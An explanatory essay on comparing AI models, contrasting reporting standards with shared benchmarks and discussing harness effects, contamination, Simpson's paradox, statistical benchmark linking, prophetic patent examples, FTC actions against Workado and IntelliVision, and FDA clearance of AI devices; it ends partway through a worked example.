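# Reporting standards, shared benchmarks and the question of which AI model performs best

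## What a reporting standard fixes and what a shared test fixes

Developers of AI models test their models and publish the results in research papers, patents and product announcements. Buyers, regulators and other researchers want to compare those results but often cannot, because each developer chose its own test cases, settings and way of scoring answers.

"Standardisation" can refer to two different remedies. A *reporting standard* is an agreed list of what a group must disclose about how it obtained a result. A *shared evaluation* is a test that all the models take under the same conditions. Either can exist without the other. For example, a developer can document a very easy test in perfect detail, and the organisers of a well-run shared test can publish a two-page summary that leaves out half the settings.

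Reporting standards are usually modelled on those in medicine. The EQUATOR Network's *What is a reporting guideline?* describes a minimum list of information that a reader needs to understand a study, another researcher needs to repeat it and a doctor needs to act on it. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides such a list for AI systems that diagnose disease. For language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, a similar list comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the AAIMES Network), in which nine countries and the European Union work on testing methods. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators state the purpose of a test, the method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty in the results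 and any conflict of interest. A developer following such a list can still choose its own test cases, as long as it reports what they were.

Published results fall far short of reporting standards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

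A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare models. One example is MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition that includes "a shared framework for the comparison of methods", but sharing the questions alone does not provide that framework. Two developers who each run MMLU in-house, with different instructions to the model and different scoring software, have used the same benchmark but have not taken part in a shared evaluation. This can easily happen because many benchmarks lack the necessary software. Of the 24 that the paper graded, 17 came without easy-to-run scripts for repeating the original results, so anyone using one of those has to improvise.

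The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a shared evaluation in 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST (2026) supplies common data, measures and scoring, and withholds the test data from the developers. The first tasks concern quantum dots, genomic data and events in video. NIST tells readers in its *FAQs* not to expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks.

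### The parts of a test

A *test set* is the collection of cases on which evaluators score software. For software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, it might be 1,000 X-rays with diagnoses that doctors have confirmed. None of those X-rays should have been used to build the software.

The *protocol* is all the choices that determine how the test runs: the cases, the prompts or settings, the number of attempts, and the scoring. For example, a protocol might allow one answer per X-ray, with no second try, and count "unsure" as wrong. Some of these choices may not have to be identical for every model. The AAIMES Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators always judge answers by the same criteria. It is more flexible about prompts and settings, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, and an evaluator who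 wants to know the most that each model can do may have to adapt the prompt to each.

The *evaluation harness* is the software that gives a model the tasks, collects its answers and scores them. If the harness accepts only the letter B and the model writes "the second option", it marks a correct answer as wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much this layer of software matters. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, put the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions to 12 models under 26 configurations, varying the order of the options, the format of the prompt and how the software extracted the answer. One model, gemma4-31b, scored 31% under one configuration and 89% under another. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one configuration, but two of them did so only once each, by one question and by three. The other two came first under the remaining 24, with median leads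 of roughly 180 and 100 questions.

Testing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools, involves a second kind of harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness from the agent harness, or scaffold, which gives the model its tools and passes the results back to it. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro in one scaffold and 55.4% in another.

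Other measurements found smaller harness effects. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), switching among three production harnesses changed about as many outcomes as running the same set-up a second time. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) adjusted for the difficulty of each benchmark and found a gap in score of 0.45 between the strongest and weakest models, but only 0.09 between the most and least favourable harnesses. That is still nine percentage points, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* puts the gains that papers present as meaningful advances at two to four. The choice of harness could well account for the gap between two good models, though it is unlikely to account for the gap between a strong model and a weak one.

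A *baseline* is the older or rival method that evaluators compare a new model with. A score of 10% on a set of very hard mathematics problems is a large improvement if the best earlier program scored 1%, though it looks bad without that comparison.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If the makers of a benchmark post its questions and answers online, a developer's software may collect that page along with millions of others. The developer's next model may then reproduce the answers without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to keep part of every test set private. It adds that this reduces the risk substantially only if the private part is large, since developers can use the released questions to generate similar training material.

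When a test sorts people or items into two groups, a single percentage of right answers doesn't distinguish missed cases from false alarms. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a system detects. If 100 patients have pneumonia and the software flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the condition whom the system wrongly flags. If it flags 5 of 100 healthy people, the rate is 5%. Medical papers often give specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false positive rate.

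These two figures depend on the patients as well as the system. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) imagine a doctor who finds two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. In one, researchers tested 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 uninfected people from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity of 97% and a false positive rate of 3%. In the other, researchers tested the general population and found 72% and 8%. The results differ because people who are plainly ill are easy to tell from people who are plainly well, and the general population contains many more who are neither. The choice of report matters a good deal for the doctor's decision. If one patient in ten has the infection, a positive result is right 78% of the time on the clinic figures and 50% of the time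 on the general population figures.

### Two models on two test sets

Testing two models on different cases can also rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the developers of Model A and Model B each test their own model on their own set of 1,000 cases, and each set mixes easy and hard cases.

| | Easy cases | Right on easy | Hard cases | Right on hard | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 800 | 768 (96%) | 200 | 152 (76%) | 92% |
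| Model B | 400 | 388 (97%) | 600 | 492 (82%) | 88% |

The headline score is the average of the two success rates, weighted by the number of easy and hard cases in the test set. A scores 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 76 = 92, and B scores 0.4 × 97 + 0.6 × 82 = 88. A's developer can truthfully advertise a four-point lead, even though B does better by one point on easy cases and by six on hard ones. A leads only because 80% of its test cases were easy, compared with 40% of B's.

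Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Causal Confirmation Measures* works through a well-known real example, a comparison of kidney stone treatments. Open surgery succeeded more often than a less invasive treatment on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Over all patients, it succeeded less often (78% against 83%) because doctors had used it mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat.

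A reporting standard would help readers compare Models A and B by having developers disclose the mix of cases they used. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that the STARD guideline for diagnostic studies already recommends reporting how severe the disease was among patients. A reader who knew the mix of cases for each model could recalculate both scores for a common mix, provided both developers meant the same thing by "hard". A shared evaluation would make this recalculation unnecessary because it would test both models on the same cases.

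### Three questions inside "which is best?"

People who ask which model is best may want to know which scores higher on the same cases, which is better for a particular use, or which has stronger published evidence, and these questions can have different answers.

Which model scores higher on the same cases is the narrowest of these questions. Once someone has settled the cases, the protocol and the harness, answering it only requires counting successes. In the example above, B scores higher on any mix of easy and hard cases, if the success rates hold on a common set.

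Whether a model suits a use depends on which mistakes matter most. The AAIMES Network gives the example of software that screens job applicants. An employer afraid of missing strong candidates wants high recall, also called sensitivity. An employer short of interviewers may prefer high precision, the share of selected applicants who are qualified. The two employers could buy different products based on the same test results.

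People can also agree on every score and still prefer different agents if they need different things from repeated attempts, as Anthropic explains. For example, one agent might have a 75% chance of success on every attempt at every task, while another always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest. On a single attempt, the first agent scores higher, 75% to 70%. A programmer who can run an agent three times and keep any solution that works will get one on about 98% of tasks with the first agent and 70% with the second. A company that needs all three attempts to succeed will get that on about 42% of tasks with the first agent and 70% with the second.

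The strength of evidence depends on the report, and a worse model can easily have the better report. The AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. If a rival gets 87 right on its own 100 questions, the four-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about five points, so chance alone could easily have produced it. A developer who reports 83% on 10,000 unseen cases, with every setting disclosed, gives readers much stronger evidence than one who reports 87% on 100 cases of its own choosing, although the second developer's model may still be better.

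For most models, readers cannot check one report against another. Reuel, Chim and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had a score from only one party. When more than one organisation had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. These cases are a small minority, so the figure may not hold for the other results, but it offers little reassurance about them.

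Some people think better reporting is enough, because readers can compare models themselves once developers fully disclose their cases, settings and results. Others think the field needs a separate benchmark that every model takes under the same conditions. Still others doubt that any benchmark can show which model is best, since the ranking may change with the use and the details of the test.

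## The case that better reporting is enough

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 200,000 test results that developers and researchers had already published, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. People who think better reporting is enough would rather fill the gaps in this record than add another test. They argue that most of the confusion about which model is better comes from missing information, that developers could supply it with little effort, and that readers could then combine the results themselves.

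The people who build reporting standards mostly don't claim that better reporting is enough. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) calls better reporting critical but treats how to evaluate models as a separate, open question. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* says that a common language for results "won't solve all of benchmarking's problems". In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues doubt that one more standard would fix even reporting unless someone also builds software to join up the existing records. All three sources treat good reporting as necessary, but anyone who thinks it is enough has to draw a stronger conclusion from their evidence than they do.

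### Confusion that a missing fact explains

A single fact can explain some puzzling results. One evaluator reported an MMLU score of 63.7 for the language model LLaMA 65B, and another reported 48.8. According to IBM Research, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, traced the gap to different evaluation harnesses after a lengthy investigation. If both reports had named the harness, readers would have known at once not to compare the two numbers.

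Sometimes a reader who has the missing fact can convert one result into the other. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. To compute it, an evaluator adds up the model's prediction errors over the text, divides by the number of units, and raises *e* to the result. Some software counts words as the units, and some counts tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads. Batzner and colleagues show that the same errors by the model Llama-2-7B give a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Those two figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word. A reader who knew that ratio could convert the first figure into the second by raising 5.47 to the power 1.28, without running the model again.

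*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case in which better disclosure would have helped readers only partly. OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Its older model o1 had also scored 59%. OpenAI said it had used a multiple-choice format in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer, and in that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues want developers to explain how such a choice might affect the results. With that explanation, readers would have known that the tie might only mean the easier format could no longer separate good models. They still would not have known about the nine-point gap,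 which SecureBio found by testing both models again.

### What current standards ask for

Every Eval Ever is a shared format for recording test results and a public database of those records. Each record covers who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings they used, and how to read the score. A score of 0.31, for example, is good on a measure of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a programming test. A record can also include every question and answer. Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records, and when two evaluators report different results, as they did for LLaMA, the database keeps both.

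The project shows how little standardisation there has been. The contributed results arrived in 31 different formats. When each format is given equal weight, an average of only 23% of the results included the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are.

*Evaluation Cards* builds on these records. For each result, it displays four signals meant to help a reader judge what the number is worth.

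| Signal | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record gives the temperature and the maximum length of an answer, plus the harness, plan and limits of the test if the model is an agent |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description of the benchmark and its results the available sources fill in |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outside party reported the result, and what known risks the benchmark carries |
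| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and measure differ by more than 5%, and which settings differed |

The cards also show exactly which part of the benchmark each score came from. A claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 "on MATH", for example, refers to its accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, one of a family of mathematics tests. Reuel and colleagues give no grades and set no pass mark because they want to make omissions visible rather than punish them.

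Their requirements for reproducibility are modest. The record of an ordinary test needs to give only two settings to pass, yet 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure fell short. For agents, the plan and limits of the test were always missing. On the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with published results from both developers and outsiders, the developers' records gave none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' gave 16.6% of them on average. These figures cover only what contributors entered in the database, so a setting in a paper's appendix could count as missing. Even so, a reader who has to search appendices for the temperature is not much better off than one who has no record of it.

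EvalCards, a separate project with a similar name, offers a short summary sheet for each model. Developers would list the types of input and output and the languages they tested, and the benchmark, metric and prompting method behind each score. They would also report safety tests and any risk assessments by outsiders. Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in the sheet for three models from public documents. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found 13 benchmark scores but could not establish the metric or the prompting method. Alibaba said it trained its Qwen3 models on 119 languages but did not say clearly which ones it had tested. The documents for OLMo 2, an open model, were fuller, but they reported safety only as a single average over six sets of questions.

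The Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports (STREAM) is narrower, covering only tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Its 28 criteria include the number of questions, the grading method, the exact version of the model, the safety measures active during the test, the number of runs and the performance of human experts. Reed and colleagues applied it to the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with their leading models in spring 2025, which were among the most detailed of that period. Google DeepMind's best-documented test met only 5 of 19 applicable criteria, counting those it met in part. Anthropic's best met 11 of 23, while one OpenAI test met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22.

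### What disclosure costs

The STREAM comparison also contains the best evidence that disclosure takes little effort. Each report left out a great deal, but they left out different things. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one of the three developers, so it was evidently possible to publish most of the information. Reed and colleagues call this "low hanging fruit" and point out that a developer could sometimes fill a gap by copying a figure from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

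Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, which showed that it was better than its predecessors but not whether it was good enough to worry about. With very little effort, Reed and colleagues added published scores of human experts on the same six tests. The model beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison was rough because the experts had taken a harder format of the test than the model had.

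Testing everything again would cost much more. IBM Research estimates that reproducing the results in the Every Eval Ever database would cost up to $370,000, not counting agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, which use far more computing power.

Some disclosures are harder to make. None of the three reports included an example question, full details of how the developer prompted the model, or the results that would have changed the report's conclusion about risk. A sample question could reveal dangerous information or leak into training data, and a good prompting method may be worth money to competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest blacking out the sensitive parts of a question and showing the full prompting details to an independent party who can vouch for them in public. The second suggestion would work, but finding, paying and trusting an outside reviewer takes much more effort than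 filling in a form.

### Years of checklists in medicine

Medical researchers have had AI checklists for longer, and have mostly not followed them in full. The Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM) appeared in 2020 with 42 items. Bhandari, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies*, applied it to 138 studies of software that analyses scans of a type of brain tumour. The average study satisfied 20 items. The yearly averages from 2018 to 2021 were 19, 21, 21 and 18, so reporting did not improve after the checklist appeared. This was an early look, and many of the later studies had probably begun before 2020. Bhandari and colleagues also found no correlation between a study's checklist score and how well its software performed, so the scores can't show which software is better.

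More recent evidence is mixed. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 studies from 2025 on brain and spine imaging. About three quarters had tested their software on data from outside the development set, but none fully met CLAIM and TRIPOD-AI, a guideline for prediction models.

That zero comes from a strict rule. Sulaimanov and colleagues judged six broad areas rather than every item, and a study could not get full marks if any area was incomplete. Two of the areas were comparison with human experts, which 18.7% of the studies included, and calibration, which 30.8% reported. Calibration means checking whether, for example, about 20% of the patients the software gives a 20% risk fall ill. Some of these gaps exist partly because experiments were never done, and a team that never compared its software with radiologists cannot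 fix that by writing a better paper.

Defenders of reporting standards can answer that poor adherence shows only that the standards haven't been properly tried. That is fair, but the standards depend on thousands of authors volunteering details, and defenders need to explain why those authors would start. Adherence may be poor partly because of the number and form of the checklists. *AI Model Reporting Standards in Health Care* (Akhmad, Slob and colleagues, 2026) found 25 standards, even after excluding those for particular medical specialties, and merged them into 134 questions. The standards ask for answers in prose, which makes it hard to search for models or compare them. Every Eval Ever is more promising because its software can turn the logs of three common harnesses directly into records. Developers then have little to write, though they still have to be willing to release the logs.

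### Correcting a comparison by arithmetic

Where developers do disclose enough, a reader can correct an unfair comparison without running anything. Models A and B scored 92% and 88%, but A had the easier test set. With the scores broken down by difficulty, a reader can work out how each model would do on an equal mix:

- Model A: 0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 76 = 86%
- Model B: 0.5 × 97 + 0.5 × 82 = 89.5%

This reverses the order, and B would stay ahead with any other mix of easy and hard cases. If A had done better on easy cases, the order would have depended on the mix, and a hospital that sees mostly hard cases could have used its own proportions to compare the models, which a single headline score from a shared test would not allow.

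In a 2023 *Science* article led by Ryan Burnell of the University of Cambridge, sixteen researchers called for such breakdowns. According to the University of Leeds' *More transparency needed about merits of AI*, they also asked evaluators to release every recorded result, including failures. They worried that a high average can hide poor performance on a small group, such as patients with a rare condition. The safety average for OLMo 2 has the same defect, because readers cannot use it to work out the score on any one of its six sets of questions.

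Reweighting can't ensure that "hard" meant the same for both models. An outsider would have to sort the individual cases by one rule, and results for individual cases are rare. Reweighting also can't make up for a small sample. A's score on hard cases comes from only 200 cases, and B's 3.5-point lead on the equal mix has a standard error of about 1.8 points. B is probably better, but the evidence is borderline.

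### Linking different benchmarks statistically

A more ambitious method compares models that have not taken the same benchmark at all. It comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models and benchmarks on a single scale with this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), that keeps the score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α, depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a slightly better model gets a much higher score.

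The scale needs a fixed point, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. From these values, the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83% for GPT-4 and about 93% for GPT-5.

Linking works through models that have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose that two benchmarks, P and Q, both have a slope of 1.

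| | Benchmark P | Benchmark Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | not tested |
| Model Y | not tested | 50% |
| Model Z | 73% | 50% |

Model X scores 50% on test P and model Y scores 50% on test Q, so a reader can't tell from these scores alone which model is better. Model Z makes them comparable because it took both tests. Its score of 73% on P puts it one unit above P's difficulty, and its score of 50% on Q puts it level with Q, so Q is one unit harder than P. Since X is level with P and Y is level with Q, Y is one unit more capable than X.

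This reasoning requires Z, or some longer chain of shared models. Without that link, one could add any number to both Y's capability and Q's difficulty without changing a predicted score, because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. In practice the slopes are also unknown, so more overlap is needed. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and found more outliers when they relaxed the rule. Their final dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

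Epoch AI, the research group where most of the work took place, produced some of the scores itself by running benchmarks with a consistent set-up, including the mathematics test FrontierMath and the science test GPQA Diamond. The other scores came from outside sources, which generally did not use the same set-up for every model. So the method already relies in part on a shared evaluation, and does so deliberately. Epoch AI has since turned the method into a regularly updated index, and its *FAQ* explains that the group's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce the effect of cherry-picking because they report a model's score whether it is good or bad.

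The method does well at its main purpose, which was to follow progress over years. Dropping benchmarks at random and refitting the formula, 100 times over, hardly changed the typical estimate of yearly progress (0.54 units against 0.55). Using a single scale also has some support. Epoch AI found that models rank in a similar order on different benchmarks, with a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones.

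It is less precise for choosing between two good models. The formula's predictions are typically off by about ten percentage points for each score. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces the error only if the errors are random, and some of them follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves working out where photographs were taken, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the photograph benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model.

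The formula also gives each benchmark a single difficulty, so it can't account for differences in set-up. If MMLU had a slope of 1, LLaMA 65B's score of 63.7% would imply a capability 0.61 units higher than its score of 48.8%. That is more than a year of progress at the frontier, and it would come entirely from the choice of harness. Other benchmarks would dilute the error in the final estimate, but correcting it would require knowing which harness produced which score. Even the most sophisticated way of pooling results therefore depends on basic disclosure of how the tests were run.

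### Shared tests need good reporting too

Better reporting would still be necessary if the field adopted a separate benchmark. A score of 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test means little to a reader who does not know which format the evaluator used, even if every model was tested in the same format. Epoch AI is confident in the scores from the tests it runs itself, but it still describes its settings and warns that models may have seen some of the questions in training.

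Organisers of shared tests also make mistakes, and detailed records help other people find them. HELM is a public set of tests that scores many language models with the same software. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 of its benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones, question by question. Most scores matched. On one reasoning test, however, the official answers from a model called Pythia were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced answers and a low score above zero. On another test, the two runs had drawn different examples from the same data despite following the same recipe. The question-by-question records exposed both faults, which a table of final scores would have hidden. But where the official files lacked details of the run, Batzner and colleagues could not always establish why the scores differed.

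## The case for a separate benchmark, and the questions it would answer

Batzner and colleagues could check HELM's results question by question because HELM had put the same questions to every model. People who want a separate benchmark think that better reports cannot replace this kind of common test. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To find out which of two models is better, someone has to test both under the same conditions or correct for the differences.
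2. A reporting standard makes developers record their conditions, but it doesn't make them use the same ones.
3. Developers also choose which tests to run and which results to publish, and a reporting standard covers only what they publish.
4. So some questions about how models compare need a test that all the models take.

The need for common conditions is mostly a matter of logic, as in the example of Models A and B, where the weaker model had the higher headline score. How much those conditions matter in practice has to be measured, and the choice of harness alone can have a very large effect. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), one model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 23.2% to 56.6% when only the software's method of extracting answers changed.

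The point about recording conditions is true by definition. OpenAI, for example, reported scores on 477 of the 500 tasks in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic ran all 500 for Claude 4. A reader who knows this still has no scores on the same tasks. Defenders of better reporting can reply that readers can often correct for a known difference, as they could by reweighting the scores of Models A and B. The argument for a separate benchmark is much weaker if such corrections usually work, which is an empirical question.

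The claim that developers select their results is empirical too. A rule requiring developers to publish all their results would reveal the ones they now leave out, but it couldn't provide results for tests nobody ran.

The conclusion applies only to some questions, and it doesn't imply that any test can show which model is best. It also relies on the unstated assumption that organisers can run a common test without introducing distortions as large as those they remove, which is again an empirical question.

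In *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025) argue that independent tests of rival medical AI products should become the norm, especially for national screening programmes, where one purchase can affect a whole population. Some of these researchers had just completed such a test in eye screening.

### What papers and patents are for

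Researchers usually publish a paper to show that a method is new or that it works. A comparison with a few older methods is often enough for that purpose, even if it leaves out the rivals that a buyer would consider.

Compressed language models store their numbers less precisely so that they can run on cheaper hardware. Developers often say that a compressed model is practically as good as the original. Singh audited 16 such claims from research papers, model documentation and software vendors. None of the developers had said in advance how large a difference would still count as equal, and none released question-by-question results for the tasks on which they based the claim. Five of the claims came with too little information for a numerical assessment. Singh does not call any of the claims false, but readers cannot check them properly.

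Choosing between two compression methods is harder, because the methods may differ very little. Singh applied two of them, GPTQ and AWQ, to the same models and tested the results on the same questions. Both use a small sample of text to decide how to compress a model. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the sample. Supporters of either method could therefore run one honest test and report that theirs was better.

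To get legal protection from a patent, an inventor has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. The invention must be new and non-obvious, but it doesn't have to outperform its rivals, and the inventor may not have tried every version described. Patent lawyers call an experiment that nobody has carried out a *prophetic example*. The US patent office accepts such examples without a guarantee that they work, according to its *Properly Presenting Prophetic and Working Examples in a Patent Application* (2021).

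One US patent describes a 46-year-old woman with shoulder pain who receives an injection of botulinum toxin. Her pain eases substantially within a week, and the relief lasts two to six months. Freilich and Ouellette (2019) explain in *Science Fiction* that the treatment had probably never taken place when the inventor applied for the patent. The patent describes the treatment in the present tense, and US rules reserve the past tense for experiments that someone has actually done.

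In *Prophetic Patents*, Freilich (2019) used software to apply this rule and count prophetic examples. The data included 559,406 US chemistry and biology patents with an examples section, and 17% of the examples in them were prophetic. About 30% of the patents contained at least one prophetic example, and 6% contained only prophetic examples. A patent agent who checked 100 of the software's classifications found nine errors. In a separate sample of 1,000 prophetic examples, 41% included detailed results, generally numbers.

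Scientists seem to miss that prophetic examples are hypothetical. Freilich examined 100 patents with only prophetic examples, along with one scientific publication citing each patent. In 99 cases, the publication did not make clear that the cited work was hypothetical. This may overstate the confusion, because an author can cite a patent for an idea rather than a result. Even so, it suggests that anyone collecting performance figures from patents could mistake hypothetical results for real ones.

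A performance figure in an AI patent may also be a forecast, although the 17% figure doesn't apply to AI. Computer patents often describe versions of an invention that nobody has built, but rarely in a separate section of examples, so Freilich's method can't count them reliably.

Better reporting would solve part of this problem. Freilich and Ouellette propose a heading such as "hypothetical experiment". The patent professionals they interviewed agreed that clear labels would not weaken a patent. The USPTO describes labelling as best practice, though applicants can still rely on verb tense instead. Labels would let readers know which results were real, but someone would still have to test an untested invention to find out how it performs.

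### Two product claims that failed

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company lacks evidence for a claim it makes to sell a product, and it has done so against two sellers of AI products.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, which it advertised as 98.3% accurate on text from systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), the company had not tested the underlying model on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis, to recognise research abstracts written by ChatGPT. They had published test results for academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two.

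The 98.3% came from academic text. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing. On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The two lower figures measure different things. The 53.2% is the model's sensitivity, but the FTC called it the accuracy rate in its news release and compared the product to a coin toss. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human texts (2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8), whereas a coin toss would wrongly flag half of them as AI. Workado's claim was still badly misleading, but the difference matters a good deal to a student worried about a false accusation.

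In this case, good reporting was enough to expose the claim, because the students had published the unflattering results along with the flattering one. The remedy also relies partly on disclosure. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a requirement that Workado post a statement of its evidence within a day of making a claim about such a product. None of this would help a customer choose between Workado's detector and a rival's, because the students tested only their own model.

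IntelliVision, which sold face recognition software for products such as home security systems, told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* (2024) compares this claim with results from NIST, which tests many companies' face recognition software. In December 2023, IntelliVision's algorithms were outside the top 100 on the false non-match rate, which measures how often software fails to match two images of the same person. IntelliVision also claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

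An honest report would have corrected IntelliVision's claim about its training data. But even perfect documentation of its own tests would not have shown how it compared with its rivals. Because a common test existed, the FTC could allege that the claim about rivals was false as well as unsupported. IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to that test in 2019, 2022 and 2023, so it could have looked up its own position.

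Both companies settled, and the FTC made both orders final. No court ruled on the allegations, but the test results were public in both cases.

### Why clearance is not a ranking

Regulators examine some products before companies can sell them, and a buyer might hope that approval identifies the better ones. In the United States, many AI medical devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains that the new device must be at least as safe and effective as its predicate.

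Suppose the predicate finds 80% of lung tumours, and two new products find 82% and 95% with equally few false alarms. Both could meet the standard and receive the same clearance. If the two manufacturers chose different predicates, a buyer could not even assume that the products met the same minimum. FDA guidance also allows a new device to have a different balance of benefits and risks from its predicate. Clearance helps keep worse devices off the market, but it does not rank the devices that pass.

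Buyers can't easily work out a ranking from the public documents either. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined summaries of 691 devices, of which 47% gave no study design and 53% gave no sample size. Among those that gave a sample size, the median was 300 participants and the range was 5 to 374,160. A reporting standard could make manufacturers fill in the missing numbers, but a study of five people would still be a poor basis for comparison with one of 374,160.

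Few trials follow how AI devices perform in practice. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered trials for only 34 of the devices, including 3 of the 1,059 in radiology. The FDA had approved 1,524 AI tools by July 2026, according to *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*. Of these, 1,164 were for radiology, so a radiology department that bought only approved tools would still have to choose among more than a thousand.

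Cleland and colleagues would allow only approved products to enter. Organisers would identify every approved product intended for the same use, then invite their makers to a common test.

### Eight questions and the tests that would answer them

A common test answers a question only if its organisers design it to do so. Published results often leave the following eight questions open.

| Question | What the test needs | Could a very good report answer it alone? |
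|---|---|---|
| Which model makes fewer errors on the same cases? | The same cases and scoring for every model | No, unless the developers happened to use the same ones |
| Is the gap larger than chance would produce? | Case-by-case results and enough cases | Only with case-by-case results on shared cases |
| How often does a model fail, counting every attempt? | A fixed number of attempts and a complete log | Yes, if readers can trust the log |
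| How does it do on cases newer than its training data? | Cases that appeared after every model's training ended | For one model, but often not for a comparison |
| Does the order hold across subgroups? | Enough cases in each group and common definitions | It can give one model's results, but not the order |
| Does it beat a simple baseline or current practice? | The baseline takes the same test | Yes |
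| What does it cost at equal accuracy? | Costs at several levels of accuracy on the same tasks | It can give the costs, but not establish equal accuracy |
| How do models with no published results perform? | An attempt to include every eligible model | No |

Using the same cases also makes it easier to tell a real gap from chance. Suppose Models C and D are tested on the same 1,000 cases. Both are right on 800 and wrong on 100. Only C is right on another 65, and only D is right on the remaining 35. C scores 86.5% and D 83.5%, a gap of three points.

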